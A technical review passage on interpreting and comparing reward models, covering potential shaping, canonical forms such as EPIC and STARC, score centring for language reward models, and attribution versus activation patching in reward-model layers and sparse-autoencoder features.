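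A policy trained on a fixed budget may therefore end up different even though the same policy is best under both rewards. Razin and colleagues found something similar with language models. They measured the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's own responses to a prompt, and proved a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward that is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that limit tenfold. A prompt offset doesn't change the variance, but squeezing the scores together reduces it.

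Their main experiment used a strong reward model in place of human judgement. They compressed its scores while keeping every response in order, creating a second model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Models trained in the usual way ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Judged by the original reward model, the policy improved faster when it trained on these less accurate models. After one pass through the data, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

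Rescaling the scores changes what is learned if anything else in the objective has a fixed size, as the penalty $\beta$ usually does. In $\exp(r/\beta)$, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and two responses that have equal reference probabilities, scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a probability of 73%, and scores of 4 and 2 give it 88%. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on the same scale before comparing them, which they describe as common practice.

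Offsets matter whenever somebody compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 3 would keep both responses in the example when the prompt contains the extra word, and discard both when it doesn't. The word's attribution of 3 is important for such uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require people to compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would constrain the offsets, leaving only one constant, shared by all prompts, undetermined. The paper recommends these comparisons for a different reason: under its assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which improves the annotations.

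Conversely, a small attribution can have large consequences. If two responses score 2.00 and 1.99, a word that adds 0.02 to the second reverses their order. On a heat map that also contains a 3-point offset, this word would have less than 1% of the maximum brightness and would be invisible. The effect of the reversal depends on how the policy uses the scores. A system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one would switch to a different response, whereas the best policy under a penalty of $\beta = 1$ would only lower the first response's probability from 50.25% to 49.75%.

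## Simplifying a reward function before explaining it

Attributing the difference between two scores removes the prompt offset from a heat map. A more general remedy is to replace the reward function with an equivalent one that is easier to read, then explain the replacement. Both functions rank all policies the same way, so any correct conclusion about that ranking drawn from the replacement also holds for the original.

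### Searching for a simple equivalent

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, by Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave, treats this as an optimisation problem. The user decides which reward functions count as equivalent to $r$, written $\hat r \sim r$, and chooses a cost $J$ that is low for functions that are easy to read. The replacement is the equivalent function with the lowest cost:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

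Jenner and Gleave count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, which is safe even if the environment later changes. Someone who will use the reward model for only one task could also allow redistribution over next states. Jenner and Gleave leave out rescaling because their plots can handle rewards of any size. Allowing rescaling would also let the search reduce some of the objectives it minimizes just by shrinking every reward towards zero.

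The method searches the equivalent functions by representing the potential as a neural network and adjusting its parameters by gradient descent to minimize the cost of the shaped reward. The reward model stays fixed, and the search uses only its scores, so it works however a developer built or trained the model.

They tried two kinds of cost. The sparsity cost is low if most rewards are near zero, so that a reader can concentrate on the few that are not:

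$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r(s,a,s'))\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$, and the average runs over a chosen set of transitions. The logarithm grows slowly for large values, so it favours a few large rewards over many small ones. The smoothness cost is low if the reward changes little from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow its trend:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\big]$$

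Here $r_t$ is the reward for one step and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the next. The rewards along the chain from A through B to C are 0 and 1. Giving A a potential of −1 and B a potential of 0 makes both rewards 1, so the smoothness cost falls to zero. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the results for several cost functions, because a reward function can be readable in more than one way.

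### Results on shaped and learned rewards

Their first tests used a 10-by-10 grid, small enough to plot the reward for every transition. In one task the reward was 1 at a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. In each case the search returned something close to the original. It also recovered a non-sparse reward for following a particular path to the goal.

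They then trained reward models for the same tasks on artificial data. Some learned from preferences calculated from the true reward. Others used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward model learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the behaviour of a policy trained alongside it. The rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after the search, though the goal tended to stand out a little more. Those learned from the expert's behaviour differed even more from the true reward, and no potential the search found could make them match it.

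In mountain car, a standard control task, a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The task has infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. They trained one reward model on preferences that followed the true reward. They trained another on preferences that followed a shaped version of it, which used the best return obtainable from each state to imitate people who already give credit for progress. The search made both learned rewards simpler, particularly the second, but some noise remained in each. Jenner and Gleave judged all these results by looking at the plots, and did not test whether readers understood the simplified rewards better.

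If a learned reward differed from the true reward only by shaping, some potential would undo the shaping exactly, and a perfect search would find a function at least as simple as the true reward. Noise left after simplification therefore means that either the search failed or no such potential exists. To check the search, Jenner and Gleave ran it in mountain car on versions of the true reward that they had shaped themselves. It recovered the true reward up to a constant when they had used either of two simple potentials, and it still simplified the reward considerably when they had used a more complicated one. They conclude that the noise in the learned rewards is probably real error.

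This inference is reasonable but weaker for complicated potentials, where the search did not fully recover the true reward. Real error also need not change what a policy learns in mountain car. Some of the noise could be harmless redistribution, which the paper's definition of equivalence excludes, and some could be too small to affect the best policy.

### The simplest form of the chain

Even a perfect search need not return the function that a designer wrote. Suppose that the agent in the chain can stay at A or B for a reward of 0, as well as move on. Write $a$ and $b$ for the potentials of A and B, and keep the potential of C at zero because the task ends there. With a discount of 0.9, the absolute rewards of the four transitions add up to

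$$|0.9b - a| + |1 - b| + 0.1|a| + 0.1|b|$$

The terms stand for moving to B, moving to C, staying at A and staying at B. Changing $a$ by one point changes the first term by one point but the third by only 0.1, so the best choice is $a = 0.9b$. The sum then becomes $|1-b| + 0.19|b|$, which is lowest at $b = 1$.

| Transition | Designer's reward | Shaped with potentials 10 and 20 | Lowest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
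| A to B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B to C | 1 | −19 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | −1 | −0.09 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Sum of absolute rewards | 1 | 30 | 0.19 |

The search would reach the last column from either of the others. The designer's reward function rewards the agent for reaching C, and the simplest version penalizes it for waiting. The two are equivalent: going straight to C is better than staying at A forever by 0.9 under both, calculated as 0.9 − 0 for the designer's version and 0 − (−0.9) for the simplest one. The penalties come from the discount, since waiting one step at B reduces the value of a reward of 1 to 0.9.

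Attributions for the two functions differ. If someone edits the transition from B to C so that the next state is B again, the designer's reward falls by 1 and the simplest reward falls by 0.1. A heat map of the designer's reward would suggest that the model rewards reaching C, while a heat map of the simplest reward would suggest that it penalizes delay. Both descriptions are correct, and they are not competing accounts of the model's goal.

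Which form is simplest by this measure also depends on how much weight each transition gets in the average. If the stays counted more than about 5.3 times as much as the moves, as they might in data from an agent that mostly waits, the designer's reward would be the simpler one. In the grid, Jenner and Gleave weighted every transition equally, and the search left the plain goal reward nearly unchanged, probably because almost every square offers some wrong move, and penalising them all would add more to the average than rewarding the few transitions at the goal.

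### Attributions for a fitted potential

Jenner and Gleave plotted the simplified rewards and left heat maps of them to later work. They suggest that heat maps might need a cost function that makes the gradients sparse instead of the rewards.

Simplification can also fail to remove an attribution that comes from shaping, as the coloured tile that marks state B shows. Under the shaped reward, the tile received an attribution of 18 in the transition from A to B, because erasing it lowered the score from 8 to −10. Suppose the search finds a potential of −10 for A and −20 for B, which undoes the shaping. The simplified score is $8 + 0.9 \times (-20) + 10 = 0$. If the fitted potential for B also depends on the tile, and becomes zero when the tile is erased, the simplified score of the edited image is $-10 + 0 + 10 = 0$, so the tile correctly receives no attribution. But if the fitted network's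 output for B depends only on the agent's position, it stays at −20 when the tile is erased. The simplified score is then $-10 - 18 + 10 = -18$, and the tile still receives 18.

Both potentials give the same simplified reward for every ordinary image, so a plot of those rewards looks the same for both. To remove shaping from attributions, the potential must also be correct for the edited images. The search can be expected to find such a potential only if it includes edited images in its average.

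### EPIC's canonical form

A canonical form avoids fitting a separate potential. It is a fixed calculation that turns all reward functions that differ by shaping into the same function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one as part of a method called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

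The capitals $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions that the user draws independently at random from chosen distributions. If $\bar\Phi$ is the average potential of a random state, shaping changes the four terms as follows.

| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
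| $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The additions sum to zero. This also holds if $s'$ is an edited image, because the calculation uses the reward model's own scores for transitions from that image, so the tile's potential would cancel exactly.

EPIC uses the canonical form to measure how far apart two reward functions are. It computes both canonical forms on a sample of transitions, finds their correlation $\rho$, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return the best policy for one reward can lose under the other, provided that the sample covers the transitions these policies make.

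That condition on coverage matters in practice. A maze experiment included a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. On transitions from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a model learned by regression. On transitions from an expert, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. But a policy trained on Mirage got a return of −30.4, against −5.5 for one trained on the regression model. When the transitions came from a policy that mixed random and expert behaviour, that policy came close to the remote state often enough to raise Mirage's distance to 0.397.

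The canonical form also requires scores for transitions that can't happen, because it draws the two states independently. The chain has nine ordered pairs of states, but the agent can make only four of those transitions. With equal probabilities for the three states, and a reward of 1 for moving from B to C and 0 for every other pair, the canonical score for A to B is 0.2. If the reward model gives 9 to a jump from A straight to C, which was absent from its training data, the canonical score for A to B falls to −3.7, even though the rewards for all possible transitions are unchanged. A heat map of this score would partly show how the model extrapolates to the impossible jump.

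Gleave and colleagues deliberately include transitions that are impossible in training, because these may become possible in another environment. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested how this choice affects EPIC's ratings of learned rewards. In a bouncing-balls task, a model learned by regression had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, nearly as far as an uncorrelated reward, yet policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on a shaped version of the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues had chosen input features for this task that were likely to cause errors on impossible transitions. In a robot-arm task with more ordinary inputs, EPIC rated a model learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference model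 earned 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the policy trained on the regression model.

### DARD and STARC

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the random states from a model of the environment. The model supplies next states that can follow from $s$ and $s'$, so nearly all the transitions are possible or close to it, and shaping still cancels. In the robot-arm task, DARD gave the regression model a smaller distance than the preference model (0.050 against 0.064), which agrees with the order of the returns. But DARD assumes that the environment won't change much after training. It also compares each transition only with its neighbours, so it becomes sensitive to noise in tasks where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward.

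Neither EPIC nor DARD removes redistribution over next states, such as the change from 1 in both rooms to 101 for red and −99 for blue. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances whose canonical forms remove both this and shaping. One of these forms uses the value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under a chosen reference policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

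This is the advantage of action $a$ under the reference policy. It averages over the next states that the action can lead to, so both rooms receive the average reward and their colour no longer affects the score. The result does not depend on $s'$, so a heat map of it could not highlight any pixel of the next state, which was the only input to Michaud and colleagues' Atari reward models. The attributions would have to go to the current state and the action.

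The form also depends on the reference policy, just as it depended on the weighting of transitions in the search. In the chain, a policy that always moves on has values of 0.9 at A and 1 at B, and the formula returns the penalties for waiting, −0.09 and −0.1. A policy that always stays has a value of zero everywhere, and the formula returns the designer's reward unchanged.

STARC measures the distance between two rewards by dividing each canonical form by a measure of its size and comparing the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can result from using the wrong reward to choose between two policies, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the reward function, which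 shaping can increase without changing how policies rank. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this form of STARC.

Estimating the canonical form by sampling is harder in a continuous task. In the robot-arm environment, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, though the correct distance was 0. They say the error comes from noise, which always increases the estimate, and point out that the distances still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. An attribution calculated from such noisy canonical scores would also be noisy, and there would be no ranking that stayed correct despite the noise.

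EPIC, DARD and STARC all reduce two reward functions to one distance, without identifying the inputs responsible for it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* comes closest to connecting this distance with attribution. It suggests applying interpretability methods to one reward model, then using the limit on lost return to extend some of the findings to nearby reward models. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) says EPIC is typically used for benchmarking and evaluation. Computing a heat map from a canonical form is straightforward in principle, since the form is built from the reward model's own scores, but these papers only propose or permit it and do not report testing it.

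### Centring the scores of language models

For a language reward model, subtracting the average score of several reference responses $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to the same prompt does the work of a canonical form:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x,y_j)$$

This is called centring, and it removes the prompt offset. In the earlier example, a long answer scored 3 and a short one 2, and adding "briefly" to the prompt changed the scores to 4 and 5. With one long and one short answer as references, the mean score is 2.5 without "briefly" and 4.5 with it. The long answer's centred score therefore falls from +0.5 to −0.5, and the short answer's rises from −0.5 to +0.5. "Briefly" gets an attribution of −1 for the long answer and +1 for the short one, instead of the +1 and +3 given by the raw scores.

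With one long and three short references, it receives −1.5 and +0.5. The difference is necessarily −2 in both cases, but the individual attributions depend on the references, much as EPIC's canonical scores depend on the chosen states.

Training can cancel offsets even when a score combines two prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives each response the average of its scores under two versions of a prompt. Each version may have its own offset, but the average of the two offsets is the same for every response in the group, so GRPO removes it.

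*Poolwise* measured how much of the variation in real scores lies between prompts. On one set of rated responses, the share was between 34% and 64% for six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but about zero for human ratings of the same responses. This suggests that prompt-level differences unrelated to rated quality can be a large part of a raw score. When *Poolwise* replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, much of the clustering by original prompt remained. Some of the clustering must therefore come through the responses, since those written for the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary.

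A word that appears in every response to a prompt can raise all their scores equally. The word then receives a large attribution in each response without affecting the model's choice among them. Comparing responses would cancel these contributions, but removing the prompt's own words from a heat map would not be enough to remove them.

Centring makes scores less useful for comparing responses across prompts. The researchers took 378 prompts with four rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. Centring with twelve references per prompt lowered the average helpfulness of the kept set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Human ratings differed between prompts in this set, and the raw scores had captured some of that difference. The average score of the references therefore reflects quality as well as any arbitrary offset, and *Poolwise*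 notes that no set of references isolates a part of the score that depends only on the prompt.

The split into a prompt-only part and the rest is a convention, because one can add any amount to $c(x)$ and subtract it from every response's remainder. *Poolwise* cites work that still estimates something like the prompt-only part. Wang and colleagues (2025) learn an offset for the prompt's template during training and subtract it before improving the policy. Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2026) predict a prompt's average reward from the prompt to decide which language model should answer it.

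### Preferences that ignore the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate a different part of the reward in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They write $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$, where $r_2$ depends only on the response. For example, $r_2$ could include a bonus for length. This bonus does not cancel in a comparison between a long response and a short one, so a policy can learn from it.

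They work with the difference in score between two responses, from which the prompt offset has already dropped out. To find the part that ignores the prompt, they keep the two responses and vary the prompt, then look for the number $d$ that makes the model indifferent on average once they subtract it:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to produce these responses. If a long response beats a short one by 3 points under one prompt and by 1 point under an equally likely one, $d$ is 2. This is the part of the model's preference for the long response that doesn't depend on the prompt. The first prompt adds 1 point to it and the second subtracts 1. For the pair affected by "briefly", the differences are +1 and −1, so $d$ is 0.

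Mao and colleagues give evidence that this part can be large. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to rescore pairs of responses under prompts drawn at random from the data. The differences in score stayed centred near their original values, so the model's preference often hardly depended on the question being answered. Their training method updates the reward model on pairs with a small $d$ first, and they report that this improves both the reward model's generalisation and the policies trained on it.

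Subtracting $d$ would change which responses the model prefers, so the result would not be an equivalent reward function. An auditor who wants to know what a policy will learn has to keep $d$, and can use the decomposition to interpret a heat map. If a phrase in the response receives a large attribution for the score difference, recomputing the attribution under unrelated prompts indicates whether the model rewards the phrase as an answer to the question or wherever it appears.

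## Attribution and intervention inside language reward models

Attribution methods can also attribute a language reward model's score to its internal parts instead of its input words. The last step of such a model is simple enough that one can write the score as a sum of contributions from its layers.

### How the score splits among layers

A transformer holds a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the reward model takes the vector $h$ at the final token and computes the score with a fixed vector $w$ and a constant $b$:

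$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Since $h$ is the sum of the final token's embedding $e$ and everything the attention parts ($a_\ell$) and MLPs ($m_\ell$) have added at that token, the score is also a sum:

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Each term is one component's contribution. Nadaf built the software library *reward-lens* around this formula and applied it to two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, for a total of 64 attention and MLP components.

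The formula is exact only if $h$ is multiplied directly by $w$. In practice, the model applies a final normalisation to $h$ first. In Llama models, this divides $h$ by its typical size and rescales each coordinate. Holding that divisor fixed at its value for the given response keeps the split exact. Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of $w$ and leaves it out of the intermediate calculations. The model's actual score includes it, and Nadaf acknowledges this small inconsistency.

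ArmoRM fits the formula less well because it has no single $w$. It predicts 19 ratings and mixes them using weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf uses the average of the 19 directions, so the contributions describe an average rating, which can differ from the score ArmoRM returns.

### Contributions and the effects of changing a layer

A component can strongly affect the score even when its direct contribution is zero. Suppose the vector has two coordinates and the score is the first one, so $w = (1, 0)$. The first MLP writes a 1 in the second coordinate if the response answers the question. The last MLP reads that 1 and adds 5 to the first coordinate. A response therefore scores 5 if it answers the question and 0 otherwise.

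Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it gave for a different input, reruns the later layers and records the change in score. Here the replacement comes from a response that doesn't answer the question.

| Component | Contribution to the score | Fall in score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0 | 5 |
| Last MLP | 5 | 5 |

A component's contribution counts only what it writes directly into the coordinates that determine the score, while patching also counts what later components do with its output. In a real model the two measures can differ more, because contributions cover only the final token, while an early layer works on every token and later attention carries the results to the final one.

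A preference pair is convenient for patching because it supplies both inputs. In a single-author preprint from April 2026, Nadaf used the first pair in each of three categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response and replaced one component's output at a time with that component's output for the other response, then ranked the 64 components by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

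| Category of the pair | Skywork: rank correlation (p-value) | ArmoRM: rank correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

The average is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. The pattern is clearest in the Skywork helpfulness pair, where the last three MLPs have the largest contributions (0.91, 1.90 and 5.60, in layer order) but patching them has almost no effect. The largest patching effects come from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09).

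Each correlation describes a single pair of responses. A low p-value is evidence that the correlation for that pair is not zero, but it doesn't show what another pair would give. It also assumes that the 64 components are independent observations, although they are connected. The figures are sensitive to a few extreme components as well. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation, which uses the sizes themselves instead of their ranks, is +0.42. Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair limitation but considers the overall conclusion robust because six combinations of model and category point the same way. This overstates the agreement, since two of the six correlations are positive and three of the four negative ones come from the same model.

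The contributions were computed on much more data. For both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf tabulates. Computing contributions for a pair takes about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes, so patching 30 pairs would take about 15 hours on the same processor.

### Can redundancy explain the result?

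Nadaf attributes the result to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths in the network compensate for changes to a late MLP, but nothing later can compensate for the loss of an early layer. Redundancy can hide an effect, as it did with the two apologies, but it can't do so for the last MLP, because no attention layer or MLP comes after it to respond to the change.

Write $u$ for everything that the other components have added to the final token's vector, $m$ for the last MLP's output there, and $m'$ for its output for the other response. Leaving out the normalisation, patching changes the score by

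$$\big(w \cdot u + w \cdot m + b\big) - \big(w \cdot u + w \cdot m' + b\big) = w \cdot m - w \cdot m'$$

This is exactly the difference between the last MLP's contributions to the two scores. For this component, attribution and patching ought to agree.

The normalisation could hide a change only if the last MLP's output points in nearly the same direction as the rest of the vector, and the preprint gives no evidence that it does. For example, if $u$ and $m$ are both $(3, 4)$, removing $m$ halves the vector from $(6, 8)$ to $(3, 4)$, and dividing either vector by its size gives the same result.

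Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that the normalisation makes little difference. It takes directions that stand for concepts such as agreement and verbosity, adds various amounts of each to the final token's vector, by default after the last layer, and measures the score. Without normalisation, the score should change in proportion to the cosine between the direction and $w$, which measures how closely they align. For Skywork, each extra unit of "agreement" raised the score by 1.002, and the direction's cosine with $w$ was 0.340, a ratio of 2.95. The ratios for all six concepts lie between 2.82 and 2.95. An almost linear last step would produce a straight-line response for any direction, although Nadaf presents this response as strong evidence that the model represents the concept as a direction. The experiment does show that linear attribution predicts small interventions well when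 only the last step follows them.

Something else must therefore explain the near-zero effect of patching the last MLP. The preprint's appendix leaves two possibilities open.

The first possible explanation is that the comparison used different quantities. The library returns a component's contribution to each response's score and the difference between the two contributions, but the preprint does not state which of these it ranked. Suppose the last MLP adds 5.60 to the preferred response's score and 5.50 to the other's. Swapping its outputs between the responses would then change the score by only 0.10. This small effect would not mean that the component was redundant or the attribution unfaithful, because the attribution would measure the contribution to one score, while patching would measure the difference between the two contributions.

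Nadaf's other results count somewhat against this possibility. Nadaf measured how the difference between the two responses' scores builds up from layer to layer. For Skywork, it reached half of its final value only about 90% of the way through the network on average, so late layers usually contribute to the difference as well as to the individual scores. The average final difference for helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so a difference of 5.60 from the last MLP would not be surprising.

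The second possibility concerns which tokens the patching changed. The two responses usually differ in length, and the library copies outputs by position, from the first token up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original output. The score uses only the final token's vector, and no attention follows the last MLP to bring in changes from other positions, so patching that MLP would have exactly zero effect. Patching the second-last MLP could affect the score only through the last layer's attention, while a change in the first layer could spread through the attention in 31 later layers. The effects would therefore tend to shrink from the first layer to the last whether or not the model had any redundancy.

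If the preferred response is the shorter one, its final token receives the output of a token in the middle of the other response, not the output that produced that response's score. Nadaf describes copying by position as right for responses that share a prompt. It lines up the prompt tokens, but patching them changes nothing, because each prompt token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, which is the same for both responses.

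One could check the contributions attributed to the last MLP for a given pair of responses by copying its output from the final token of one response to the final token of the other. After allowing for the normalisation, the change in score should match the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses. A mismatch would point to an error in the calculation.

Large effects from patching early layers also need careful interpretation. If we replaced all of the first layer's output vectors for one response with those for another response of the same length, the model would give exactly the second response's score, because the later layers would receive nothing from the first response. Patching the first MLP comes close to this. Its output at each position depends heavily on the word there, so a large effect mostly shows that the score depends on the text, which we already know.

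The swap is also incomplete, because the original word embeddings and the output of the first attention component stay in place. Later layers receive a mixture of the two texts, matched by word position. A complete replacement would change the score by the difference between the two responses' scores. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average difference for helpfulness pairs, which suggests that the mixture's score was unlike either response's, though the preprint doesn't give the difference for this pair. The library has a check for outputs far from those the model normally produces, but Nadaf reports no results from it for this swap.

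These objections don't explain every result. For Skywork's correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in the middle of the network, led by layer 11 at 15.75. The two-coordinate example also shows that contributions can fail to predict patching effects even when there is no error. But the experiment gives little evidence about how much the two disagree in practice, or that redundancy is the reason.

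### A reward model that adds up its features

Even if a layer's contribution is faithful, it reveals little about what the model rewards, because a layer does many things at once. A sparse autoencoder, which provides smaller and more readable parts, is a network trained to reconstruct a vector from a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature represents one recognisable thing. If $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the vector is approximately $\sum_i z_i d_i$ plus a constant, and feature $i$ contributes about $z_i (w \cdot d_i)$ to the score. *reward-lens* includes this calculation, but Nadaf leaves running it to future work. Any part of the vector that the features fail to reproduce would remain unexplained.

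Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the remainder by making the features part of the reward model. They call the result SARM. They train an autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of a Llama model, using 50 million text sequences and only the final token of each sentence, so that the features describe whole sentences instead of single words. They then discard the upper half of the network and compute the score from the features directly:

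$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response. Training on 80,000 preference pairs sets the weights $w_i$ and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder, while the autoencoder's parameters stay fixed.

Setting an active feature to zero lowers SARM's score by exactly $z_i w_i$, so the attribution is faithful to that intervention by construction, with no redundancy or interaction between features. It may not match the effect of editing the text, because a new sentence can change many features at once. Only the strongest features stay active, so when an edit removes one, another can become active.

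To name the features, Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activate each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. One feature with a positive weight was labeled "Ethical considerations". Its examples include a warning about sharing sensitive information, which fits the label, and a polite closing line inviting further questions, which doesn't obviously fit. The amount the feature adds to the score can be calculated exactly, but the label is a guess from examples and could be wrong without affecting any of the numbers.

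An exact attribution can still mislead. For example, another positively weighted feature represents calculations and programming. Two answers to a mathematics question are both likely to activate it, so most of its contribution would cancel when the answers are compared, as a prompt offset does. The attributions for a preference are the terms of $\sum_i (z_i - z'_i) w_i$, where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the two responses and $w_i$ is its weight.

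Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could change the model's preferences through a single feature. They chose the feature most associated with safe responses in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored responses from another benchmark. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. They take this as evidence that features are causally controllable. However, it follows from the formula that changing a feature's weight changes the score wherever that feature is active and nowhere else. The test does show that this feature was active mainly on the intended responses, which supports its interpretation. They plot the results for only this feature and don't report how many preferences changed.

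Readable features did not make SARM less accurate. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a Skywork model that keeps the full network. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized one lowered the score to 68.4. However, a developer has to build a reward model this way from the start. SARM's attributions explain only its own scores, so an auditor can't use them to learn what an existing reward model responds to.

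### Shapley values for features in the middle of a network

In an existing model, features usually affect the output through many further layers of calculation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can predict those effects. It uses sentences from film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, rather than a reward model.

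Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative reviews using autoencoder features from the seventh layer of GPT-2. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times difference to attribute the probe's output to these features. But they measured causal effects by changing features inside GPT-2 itself and recording how much this favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. A method could therefore explain the probe perfectly and still predict the effects in GPT-2 badly, if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

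Across 116 features, the size of an attribution correlated with the size of the causal effect at about 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients with a non-linear probe. Correlations that took direction into account were close to zero or slightly negative. The attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. One would expect methods that share the same assumptions to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

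Arithmetic partly explains the poor result for direction with the linear probe. All three methods give a feature its probe weight multiplied by the difference between its value and a background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed results over 2,000 sentences. The sentences and the background come from the same collection, so positive and negative differences nearly cancel, and the sign of what remains is mostly chance. The probe weights alone, which aren't affected by this cancellation, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

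Keeping each sentence's attributions separate avoids the problem, but it improved the result only slightly. Among features active in a given sentence, the average correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe, compared with −0.311 when the attributions were averaged.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known purpose, adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleting the one emotional word from another. SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it hadn't 79.2% of the time for additions and 52.0% for deletions, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that deletions score lower because they spread small changes over many features. Attribution to active features may also be poorly suited to deletions, since the feature for a deleted word may no longer be active. If the same holds in reward models, heat maps will be less useful for explaining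 why a response lost points for leaving something out. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a reward score as the output.

### Features that shift while the meaning stays the same

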